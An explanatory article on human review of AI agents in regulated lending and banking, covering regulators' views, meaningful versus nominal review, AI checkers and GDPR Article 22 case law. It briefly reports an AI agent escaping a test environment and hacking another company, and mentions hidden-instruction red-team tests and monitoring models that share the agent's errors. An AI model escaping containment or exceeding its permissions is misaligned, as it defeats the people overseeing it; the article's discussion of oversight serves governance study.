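# Human review of AI agents before their outputs affect regulated financial decisions

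## What is reviewed, by whom and when

In human review of AI agents, a person checks what an AI system has produced before a bank, lender, insurer or broker acts on it. This matters most for regulated decisions about customers, such as refusing a loan or holding a payment. Law or a supervisor subjects these decisions to duties such as treating the customer fairly, giving reasons or allowing a challenge. Firms can carry out the review at two points. In release review, a person reads an agent's test responses before the firm puts the agent into service. In decision review, a person reads a live output before it affects a customer.

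Agents are still fairly new to this work. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, found that banks used generative and agentic AI mostly for productivity and customer service, and thought they might later use it for material financial decisions. Some firms are already close to that. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, describes firms that use AI for corporate credit risk memoranda and for reports of suspected money laundering. These firms also mentioned difficulty keeping a human in the loop when the system is an agent.

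Two years earlier, Michael Hsu, then the OCC's acting head, had predicted that AI in banking would probably develop as electronic trading did, in a speech that ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) covers. In electronic trading, computers first supplied inputs to human traders, then worked beside them as co-pilots, and finally executed trades themselves. Hsu wanted banks to have controls and accountability in place before taking each step.

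### A lending agent

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model, plans steps, uses tools or data sources, and produces outputs or takes actions with limited human direction. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes agents that member firms are beginning to explore. Some talk with customers, while others work through fraud alerts, watch for market manipulation or execute trades.

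The running example is an invented case. A woman applies for a personal loan and states an income of $5,200 a month. The lender's AI agent reads the application and the three payslips she uploaded, calculates what share of her income would go to debt payments, recommends refusal and drafts the letter of reasons. (US law requires such a letter, called an adverse action notice, when a lender refuses credit or offers worse terms.) Two payslips show $5,200, and the third shows $1,900 because she took unpaid leave that month. The agent averages the three to $4,100. With the new loan, her debt payments would be $1,800 a month, or 44% of that average, which is above the lender's limit of 40%. But the lender's policy is to disregard a single month of unpaid leave. The agent should have used her usual pay, which puts the share at 35%, so its recommendation is wrong.

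A credit score is much easier to check than the lending agent's output. A typical scoring model takes a fixed set of fields and returns one number, which is always the same for the same field values. A statistician can compare thousands of these scores with the defaults that followed. US bank regulators had such models in mind in April 2026 when they defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", a definition that Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes. The lending agent returns a paragraph of free text and a proposed action after several steps. It could open the wrong document, misread a figure, apply the correct rule to bad data, or write a letter that does not match its calculations. One risk of agents, according to Ruppert, is that long chains of steps make an outcome hard to trace or explain.

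The agent's answers also vary between runs. Given the same three payslips twice, it might average them on one run and detect the unpaid leave on the next. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC wants testing to account for the chance that a system behaves differently when it receives similar prompts. A tester who runs each case once therefore sees only one of the answers the agent might give.

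### From configuration to release

The manager who owns the loan product, the engineers and a compliance officer configure the agent, so they are the first people who can influence the refusal letter. They review its instructions, lending rules and permissions before there are any outputs, when they can still change nearly everything. They decide which databases the agent may open and whether it may send a letter or only draft one. Permission to send can matter more than the quality of the language model. *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework for bank examiners, states that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (The title is the federal government's current name for artificial intelligence.)

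The framework creates no new duties for banks, but it describes what a bank might document at this stage. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what the system is for, what it is not for, who may invoke it, what it may access and when a person must review or suspend it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a bank may state these limits in testable terms, and may separate what the agent does alone from what calls for review, approval, abstention or escalation. "Assists with underwriting" is too vague to test, but a bank could test a limit such as "Stops and asks a person when average pay differs from stated income by more than 10%". That limit would have caught the applicant with the unpaid leave, whose average pay is 21% below the income she stated. A limit written months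 before she applied may therefore determine whether anyone looks at her payslips.

Testers next run the agent in a sandbox, a test environment with no connection to real customers or live systems, and feed it invented or past applications. If the engineers log every step, testers can see which payslip the agent opened, what figure it took from it and which rule it applied. For past applications, they can also compare the result with a human underwriter's decision. The sandbox also allows tests that nobody should run on a live customer's case, such as altering one payslip and running the case again, or hiding an instruction to the agent inside an uploaded document. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions red-team testing, in which people play the attacker, and the use of a second language model to grade the first one's answers.

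In release review, a person or committee with the power to refuse release reads a sample of the test letters and the error counts from these tests. They can release the agent, release it with narrower permissions, or send it back. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC thinks a use approved for internal research may need further review before it reaches customers or bears on decisions. For example, an agent that has been summarizing payslips for underwriters may need another review before it starts drafting refusals.

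### After release

Once the agent is live, the lender has to choose how closely its staff will oversee it. With a human in the loop, an output has no effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. The OCC uses the terms this way, according to Morrison Foerster, but usage varies. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "in the loop" for real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system, reserves "on the loop" for lower-risk systems, and adds "human in command" for ultimate authority over what a system is for. In February 2026, the US Treasury and its industry partners issued a lexicon of AI terms because inconsistent vocabulary was harming governance and oversight, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

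When an underwriter reviews an agent's recommendation to refuse a loan, she opens the applicant's file, which includes a draft refusal letter. If the software is good, she sees the application, payslips, calculation and letter together. She can approve the refusal, edit the letter, ask the applicant about the month of low pay, or override the recommendation and grant the loan. *Human-in-the-loop output review*, part of a reference design from FINOS, an open-source software foundation for finance, describes controls inside the application that let users review, approve or modify an agent's output before anyone executes or shares it.

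When a human reviewer is on the loop, the agent sends decision letters without her approval while she monitors refusal rates and complaints on a dashboard. She can pause the agent, which may spare the next applicant, but she doesn't review a refusal before it is sent, so this monitoring is not decision review. It may suit other work better. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend it for financial fraud detection, where periodic intervention can reduce risk without slowing operations.

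Escalation is a middle course between checking every letter and checking none. It sends a case to a person only when a stated trigger is met, such as value, uncertainty or harm to the customer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives a welfare example that applies easily to lending. A benefits system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income someone declared. The EDPS also cautions that systems often fail to detect their own limits, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue unless its designers built in a way to hand over the case. This is a problem for triggers that rely on the agent's own confidence. If an agent averages three payslips without detecting anything unusual, it will not report uncertainty, but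 a fixed 10% rule would still work, since ordinary software can apply it outside the language model.

The auditor reviews last, weeks or months later. Unlike the earlier reviewers, she can see hundreds of refusals side by side, the rate at which underwriters overrode the agent, and the complaints that followed. She cannot stop a letter that has already gone out, but she can have the lender reopen the case and look for others like it. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's thinking on remediation includes identifying everyone affected by an error, which here would mean every applicant with a month of unpaid leave.

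These reviews depend on records. The OCC's criteria for rating a use include whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, as Legal 500 also notes. If the log holds only the final letter, the auditor can see that the agent judged income too low, but not why. Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025) advises community banks to keep logs that nobody can alter when agents assemble suspicious activity reports, and to have a person sign off on each filing.

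### Fit for the job, or right for this customer

Release review checks whether an agent is accurate enough to use, while decision review checks whether its output is right for a particular applicant. A good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the other. Suppose the lender runs 500 past applications through the sandbox and finds that the agent gets income wrong in 10 of them. The committee could reasonably conclude that a 2% error rate, which may be lower than the staff's, makes the agent fit for the job. If 5,000 people then apply each month and the rate holds, the agent will get about 100 incomes wrong each month. The test results don't identify those applicants, so someone has to check payslips to find them.

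The underwriter sees one applicant at a time, and each letter looks plausible on its own. If the agent misreads irregular pay more often than steady pay, and so refuses seasonal workers who ought to qualify, she may correct a few of the mistakes without noticing the pattern. Release review can find the pattern if the testers include enough seasonal workers.

A release decision can also become outdated. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary, or when model updates, new prompts or third-party modifications change how a system behaves. For example, an agent that a lender approved in March could behave differently by May because the vendor replaced the underlying model.

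The EDPS regards oversight of live operation, which includes decision review, as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But it also warns firms against using reviewers to make up for a weak system, since a firm that expects its staff to catch the errors may skimp on testing. The lending case shows why testing matters, because correcting the payslip rule once, before release, takes far less work than relying on a busy underwriter to spot the same mistake 100 times a month.

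### Meaningful and nominal review

Having a person in the right place is not enough. Meaningful review is review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, who uses them. Nominal review exists on paper but has little or no chance of changing the outcome. (Courts and data protection authorities have their own tests of when human involvement counts.)

An underwriter whose screen shows only the draft letter and an approve button cannot discover the mistake. The letter gives insufficient income as the reason and cites a ratio of 44%, which is over the limit, so everything she can see is consistent. If she also has the payslips but her queue allows only half a minute per file, she will probably still miss the error. With enough time, she may spot it but let the refusal stand if every override depends on a manager who dislikes overrides.

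The OCC says a reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and capacity, which is close to the definition above. In its summary, the National Law Review adds that an approval that amounts to little more than a click will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig warns in particular about volume and about monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene. The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues, and three of them are similar to the OCC's: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, and the agency to override. The fourth, fitting intentions, is a useful addition because an underwriter could have the payslips, the time and the authority, and still approve refusals without properly checking them if her bonus depends on how many files she closes.

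The EDPS also asks for more than the definition used here, because it calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions. A lender would find this hard to show from its ordinary records. An underwriter who approves 99% of the agent's letters may not be checking them, or the agent may be right 99% of the time, and the approval rate would be the same in both cases.

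### Older controls in finance

Financial firms used versions of these checks long before they used language models. In many payment departments, one employee enters a transfer and a second releases it, so that neither can move the money alone. At brokerages, a licensed supervisor approves advertisements and many other communications before customers see them. Lenders have their credit models tested by people who did not build them.

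Decision review developed from the second signature, but it takes more judgment. Someone releasing a payment checks whether the amount and account number match an invoice, while the underwriter has to decide whether a chain of reasoning is sound. Sign-off on communications is more similar, since the supervisor reads prose for accuracy. But one approved advertisement may go to thousands of people, while the lending agent writes a new letter for each applicant, so approving one letter doesn't cover the next.

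Release review is closest to model validation, which has the longest documented history of the three. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and broader guidance on model risk in 2011. In April 2026, it rescinded both and replaced them with a single set of guidance, announced in OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation should generally come before a model's first use and be as rigorous as the model's complexity and materiality warrant. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes an exception for urgent business needs if the bank has compensating controls.

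That guidance does not cover the lending agent, because the bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of its scope. The OCC said the regulators planned a request for information on the subject. The OCC's framework for examiners followed in November and is tentative about these systems. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive".

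## Arguments for human approval and against relying on it

Regulators, firms and researchers disagree about how useful it is for a person to review an AI agent's work. Some want a person to approve every output that matters to a customer. Others would require approval only in riskier cases. A third group, including some regulators, thinks that checking individual outputs is too weak a safeguard to rely on, and that firms should decide who is accountable for the whole process.

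For now, most agents in UK finance appear to support human decisions. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) covers a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. People disagree about whether this arrangement protects customers and whether it can last as agents take on more work.

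### A person should approve every consequential output

Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, came close to this position in May 2026. In an interview carried in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, she said people should check the results when a bank uses AI for credit assessments. She wanted checks at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, as well as at the end, and thought more complex models need more human control.

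Her colleague Alain Otaegui asked for less human involvement in compliance work. He said the technology to fully automate customer identity checks already exists, but that banks should keep at least a minimum of "human on the loop", meaning that a person monitors the process. The EBA officials therefore did not demand a signature on every output.

One argument for requiring human approval is that some errors are hard to undo, so monitoring can catch them too late to help the customer. If an agent releases a payment to a fraudster, the money may be gone before anyone reviews the transaction. If it wrongly refuses a loan to someone who needs a car for a new job, the applicant may lose the job before the lender corrects the decision.

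Another argument for human approval is that a person can notice circumstances missing from the data. The applicant with the low payslip had taken unpaid leave, and an underwriter might guess this and call her to check. The EDPS considers human judgment essential in situations that a system's designers did not foresee, provided that the person has enough time and a suitable interface. This argument holds only if the lender lets the underwriter contact the applicant or her employer. Otherwise the underwriter has only the same three payslips as the agent.

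The argument about responsibility would hold even if the agent rarely made mistakes. A lender that refuses someone credit arguably owes that person a decision-maker who understands the reasons, can listen to objections and can answer for the result. An agent can produce an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or hold it liable. Merkeviciute made the related point that human bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how a bank used AI and how it reached an outcome.

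But a signature doesn't guarantee a responsible decision-maker. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure even if she had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology and its makers. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them. Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had rarely practiced.

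An underwriter with half a minute per file is in a similar position. If the refusal turns out to be unlawful, the record will show that she approved it. Supporters of human approval can fairly reply that Elish's argument is against nominal review, and that the remedy is to give the underwriter more time and authority. But giving her more time costs the lender much more than getting her signature, and the applicant cannot tell from the refusal letter how carefully anyone read the file.

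Simple arithmetic supports Merkeviciute's call for checks along the chain. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on each loan file and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects them, the agent will complete only about 82% of files without a mistake (0.99^20). A person who checks the income figure early can stop an error in it before it reaches the debt ratio and the letter, where it is harder to spot.

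Nobody can confirm every step an agent takes, though. A June 2026 draft report from the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for finance, noted that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and err at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A lender that wants checks along the way must therefore pick a few steps, and will presumably pick the ones where a mistake would do most harm.

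Waiting for approval can also hurt customers. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where slow people hold up fast systems and human bias makes consistent systems inconsistent. A rule that every payment must wait for a person protects customers when a payment is fraudulent, but when an agent wrongly flags someone's wages as suspicious, that person goes without the money until a reviewer releases it.

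### Approval should follow risk

Financial firms pressed for this approach when the FSB consulted on its draft. GFMA (2026), a global federation of trade associations for banks and other capital-markets firms, asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight for every use of AI, and to make oversight proportionate to how much each use matters. It argued that for low-risk and internal work, automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work well and be easier for firms to sustain than manual checks that add nothing.

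FSB (2026) lists more than 100 respondents, including GFMA and public-interest groups such as Finance Watch and Better Markets. GFMA represents the firms that would pay for the reviewers, but its letter is less self-serving than one might expect. GFMA wrote that the FSB should judge human oversight by whether it is "effective in practice", and not by whether a review step formally exists. The hurried underwriter's review would fail that standard if it were applied seriously.

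The letter is also roughly consistent with the EBA officials' view of loan refusals. GFMA's examples of light oversight are internal productivity tools, which it contrasts with uses that affect customers. The disagreement is about work in between, such as a chat agent telling a customer what a transfer will cost. Each answer is minor, but a wrong one may still break the law, and an agent may give thousands a day.

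One way to handle that volume is to have people approve the rules an agent proposes. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new fraud-detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it goes live. According to the FSB's case study, the agent has helped write or update 75% of the rules for card fraud. Partly because of the agent, the bank's fraud losses over six months were more than a fifth lower than a year earlier. Those figures don't show how much the analysts' approval contributed, because they include no comparison with unreviewed rules. Each decision an analyst makes affects many payments, but no analyst looks at a particular customer's case before a rule blocks their card.

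Supporters of risk-based approval can also point to how lenders treat their staff. A manager doesn't usually countersign every decision an experienced underwriter makes, so an agent with a good record might seem to deserve similar freedom. The FSB's draft encouraged the comparison by advising firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". GFMA objected to the phrase, and the FSB removed it from its final guidance in October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the new wording is that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

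The FSB was right to drop the comparison. An underwriter who has judged 500 ordinary files well probably understands what an income check is for, so she will probably handle an unusual payslip correctly. An agent's success on the same 500 files is weaker evidence that it will handle the payslip correctly. When the underwriter misunderstands a policy, the mistake affects only her own files, whereas an agent may repeat it for every applicant.

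Another argument for selective approval, which is not in GFMA's letter, concerns the limits of human attention. Its classic source is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed process plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. She cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot be relied on to monitor for rare faults.

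Reading loan files is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but rare faults are still a problem. If the lending agent gets 100 of 5,000 files wrong each month, an underwriter who reads them all will find nothing wrong in 49 out of 50. If a trigger instead sends her only 500 files, including 80 of the 100 with errors, about one in six will be wrong, and she will have ten times as long for each.

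The drawback is that nobody sees the other 20 errors. The trigger tends to miss the errors that look most ordinary, because it detects only signs that someone anticipated. A rule that flags differences between average pay and stated income catches the unpaid leave, but it would miss the error if an agent copied another applicant's debts into the file.

Bainbridge's paper also contains an argument against this approach. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which is often the hardest part. Operators also lose the skills this work requires because they no longer practice them. An underwriter who sees only exceptions could lose her sense of what an ordinary file looks like. The EDPS raises a similar concern about the assumption that machines will handle routine work while people supply the nuance. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had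 too little training and information and struggled to override an automated system that pushed the nose down.

Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* cites a finding that about 60% of finance leaders worry that relying too much on AI may hold back employees' critical thinking and judgment. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or else train on a simulator. A lender could similarly have its underwriters decide some ordinary applications without seeing the agent's recommendation, though this would use up some of the time that selective review saves.

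Someone also has to decide what counts as risky. GFMA wants firms to develop their own ways of assessing risk, because they know their business best, and it includes the potential effect on customers among the factors. But a wrongly refused $3,000 loan is trivial to a bank and may be serious for the applicant, and the bank has fewer cases to review when it classes more of them as minor. CNA reports that the FSB's final guidance asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should also reflect a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

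Merkeviciute and the FSB both treat complexity as a reason for more human oversight, and it is one, because complex systems can fail in more ways. But complexity also makes a system harder to review, so reviewers may be least able to help with the systems that are supposed to get the most oversight.

### Individual review is too weak to lean on

By early 2026, some people in the industry thought human approval was already failing. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had told the Bank of England that older ideas about control were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes.

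In May, regulators made a similar criticism in public. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB regarded human oversight of individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought it more important to retain overall accountability, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have before using the technology.

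The EBA's demand, made in the same month, was different. If the lending agent misreads payslips, under Merkeviciute's approach a person would check the income figure. Under the approach Alexander describes, an executive would also answer for the lending process that produced the error, and so would have a reason to correct the rule itself.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made a more radical criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. His argument is about government, so it needs some adapting for banks.

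Green then argued that such policies can also do harm, by helping to bring flawed algorithms into use. When an agency wants to use an algorithm that people have reason to distrust, the policy allows it as long as an official has the final say. The official cannot reliably correct the algorithm, but her presence makes it look legitimate to the public. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

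Green proposed to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A bank has no electorate, so only the first step transfers easily to banking. A supervisor could ask a lender for evidence that its underwriters catch the agent's mistakes before accepting their approval as a safeguard.

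The EDPS describes a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organization should presume that the decisions are automated and put matching safeguards in place. For a lender, this would mean testing the agent as if no underwriter would read its letters.

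A good reply to Green is that a safeguard can be too weak to rely on and still be worth having. If underwriters catch only 30 of the agent's 100 monthly errors, 30 people get a correct decision instead of a wrong one. The critics must also argue that lenders with reviewers test their agents less, or deploy agents they would otherwise have rejected. That is plausible, but it concerns how organizations behave, and a survey of policies cannot show how often it happens.

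The proposed alternative has weaknesses too. In the UK, named senior managers are personally responsible for parts of a financial firm. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, extended this responsibility to AI systems in an October 2026 speech that The Legal 500 summarizes. But Rundle (2026) argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that the FCA's recent findings do little to clarify what it expects.

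According to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions. Mondaq reports that knowledge of an AI system is also usually spread across technology, operations, compliance and risk teams. An executive may be accountable for the lending agent without knowing what the engineers know about its payslip errors.

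Even a well-informed executive sees mainly totals. She may learn in June that the agent wrongly refused 20 seasonal workers in April. She can have the lender write to them, but that will be too late for those who have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Accountability for the process works best where the firm can reverse its mistakes quickly and cheaply. Large payments also need a safeguard that acts beforehand, such as a limit on what the agent may send, or the hard blocks and kill switches that Mondaq lists among the safeguards already in use.

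### AI that checks AI

Other AI systems might be able to monitor agents if people cannot keep up. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB accepted in its June draft that continuous human monitoring of individual agent decisions becomes impractical as agents multiply. It expected firms to eventually need AI systems that alert a person when an agent drifts outside its limits, though firms and their staff would remain accountable. Some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

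A checking model can read all 5,000 loan files, examine every intermediate step and check the last file as thoroughly as the first. It can also run before a letter goes out, so it offers some of the protection of human approval without the wait for a human reviewer.

The main objection is that the checker may share the errors of the model it checks. The two models may come from the same vendor, have been trained on much the same text, or have the same gap in their instructions. If nobody told either model to disregard a month of unpaid leave, the checker will average the three payslips, get $4,100 and confirm the refusal.

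Misunderstandings shared by both models can let many more errors through, as a hypothetical example shows. If the checker misses one in five of the agent's errors, for reasons unrelated to why the agent went wrong, 20 of every 100 errors get through. But if 50 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the checker misses all 50 of those and 10 of the rest, so 60 get through. In both cases the lender sees two models that nearly always agree.

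A lender can reduce the overlap between an agent and its checker by using a checker from another vendor, giving it different instructions or having ordinary software apply fixed rules. The lender may struggle to confirm that this has worked. GFMA notes that most of the large language models in finance come from a few providers, which do not give firms access to their training data or testing methods. The FSB's draft warned that dependence on a few providers could push institutions toward similar behavior. The same dependence could make a checker resemble the agent it checks.

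A human reviewer isn't fully independent of the agent either, because she usually reads its recommendation first. The EDPS warns that a system's output can frame the choices a person sees and steer her toward a conclusion. It is useful to compare the errors she would miss with those the checking model would miss. She may accept a plausible letter too readily but know what unpaid leave is, while the model may recalculate every ratio correctly but fail to account for the policy's purpose. If they miss different errors in this way, a lender gains more from using both than from adding a second reviewer or a second model.

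Someone must also check the checker. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that an automatic alarm can relieve the operator of watching for rare faults, but someone must then notice when the alarm stops working. A lender could deal with part of the problem by planting outputs known to be wrong among the real files and counting how many the checker flags. This would measure the checker's performance only on the kinds of error the testers thought of.

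### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Much of this disagreement is about whether reviewers catch errors. The effect of review on accuracy depends on the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. When errors are rare, even a low false override rate can add more errors than review removes. Suppose underwriters correct 60 of an agent's 100 wrong files but also wrongly change 2% of the 4,900 correct ones. They remove 60 errors and add 98. Requiring human approval for every output would then make decisions less accurate overall, although the new errors might be less harmful than the old ones. With a false override rate of 0.2%, the underwriters would add only about 10 errors, so review would leave about 50 fewer errors overall.

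The positions also differ on how well tests before release predict an agent's behavior afterward. If the tests predict it well, a lender can fix most errors during testing and needs fewer people to review live files. GFMA favors lighter review for many uses but shares the OCC's concern that agents can change after release. The FSB's final report raises the same concern, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Test environments can also fail to contain agents. CNA notes that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from one and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

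Finally, the positions depend on what review costs and who pays for it. Reading 5,000 loan files takes 500 hours a month at six minutes a file, but about 42 hours at half a minute. Banks are under pressure to choose the faster review. The Business Times reported that HSBC was looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would shrink its middle and back offices, which employ many of the people who could check an agent's work. The lender would pay for the 500 hours, but the applicant bears much of the loss from a wrong refusal.

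## Laws and court rulings on when human involvement counts

Data protection law gives lenders a reason to pay for careful review. In the EU and the UK, a refusal that no person meaningfully reviewed counts as solely automated, even if an employee signed it, and the lender then has more obligations to the applicant. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it. In the United States, federal law on credit refusals makes no distinction based on human involvement, but California's privacy rules do.

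The laws are easier to compare when applied to the same example. Suppose the underwriter opens the file of the applicant who took unpaid leave. She reads the draft letter, sees a debt ratio of 44% against a limit of 40%, and approves the refusal after ten seconds. She has the authority to override the agent, and the payslips are one click away, but she doesn't open them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

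Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives denial of credit or insurance as examples. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if an applicant doesn't invoke it.

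Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender can fully automate a decision on a loan application only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorizes it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require the lender to disclose the automated decision and give the applicant meaningful information about the logic behind it. If an underwriter meaningfully reviews a refusal before it is issued, Article 22 and these particular duties don't apply.

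The GDPR doesn't define "solely". The EU's data protection authorities warned in guidelines revised in 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They wanted oversight to be more than a token gesture, and to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They said human involvement would not count if, for example, an employee routinely applied automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. They also advised firms to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs.

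The underwriter has the authority and perhaps the competence, but she can't have considered the relevant data, because the payslips would have shown her the error. If the lender's logs showed ten-second approvals all month, it would have a weak case for calling this one a lapse in an otherwise sound process, since the authorities' example is about routine behavior.

If the refusal is solely automated, the lender needs one of the three exceptions, and would probably argue that automation is necessary to process 5,000 applications a month. The authorities interpret necessity narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work. The lender already pays someone to open every file, which could count against it.

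The European Commission proposed to loosen this exception in November 2025. Under its proposal, a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The change does not appear to have become law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, still described Article 22 as a restriction in mid-October 2026, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) set out the same right and three exceptions in November. (Uber has appealed the fine, which the Dutch data protection authority imposed under Article 22.)

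### When a score is itself the decision

Lenders often refuse loans because of a credit score from another company. In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered which company makes the decision in such cases. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

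The woman complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. In December 2023, the Court ruled that it can be.

The Court examined three conditions. The first was a "decision", which it interpreted broadly enough that it could include the calculation of a probability. The second was automated processing, which the score met because the GDPR's definition of profiling covers automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. The third was a significant effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases because of a low score, so the Court of Justice concluded that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

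The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would, but it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant would have no right to an explanation from anyone able to give one.

The ruling covers a score only if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. The Court did not say how strong this reliance must be, so national courts must decide that from the facts.

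The lending agent differs from SCHUFA because it works inside the lender, which holds both the calculation and the final decision, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. An outside vendor that sent the lender a recommendation on each applicant would be more like SCHUFA. But many vendors handle data on their client's instructions, whereas SCHUFA chose its own scoring method.

A court could still apply the factual part of the test within one company by asking how often the underwriter refuses when the agent recommends refusal, though a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether she checks the files. It would be better to ask what she relied on. If a careful underwriter recalculates income from the payslips, her refusal is based on those documents and would be the same without the agent's recommendation. The hurried underwriter has only the recommendation to go on, so her refusal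 draws on it about as strongly as possible.

If the refusal counts as automated, the applicant gains a right to an explanation. In the later case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

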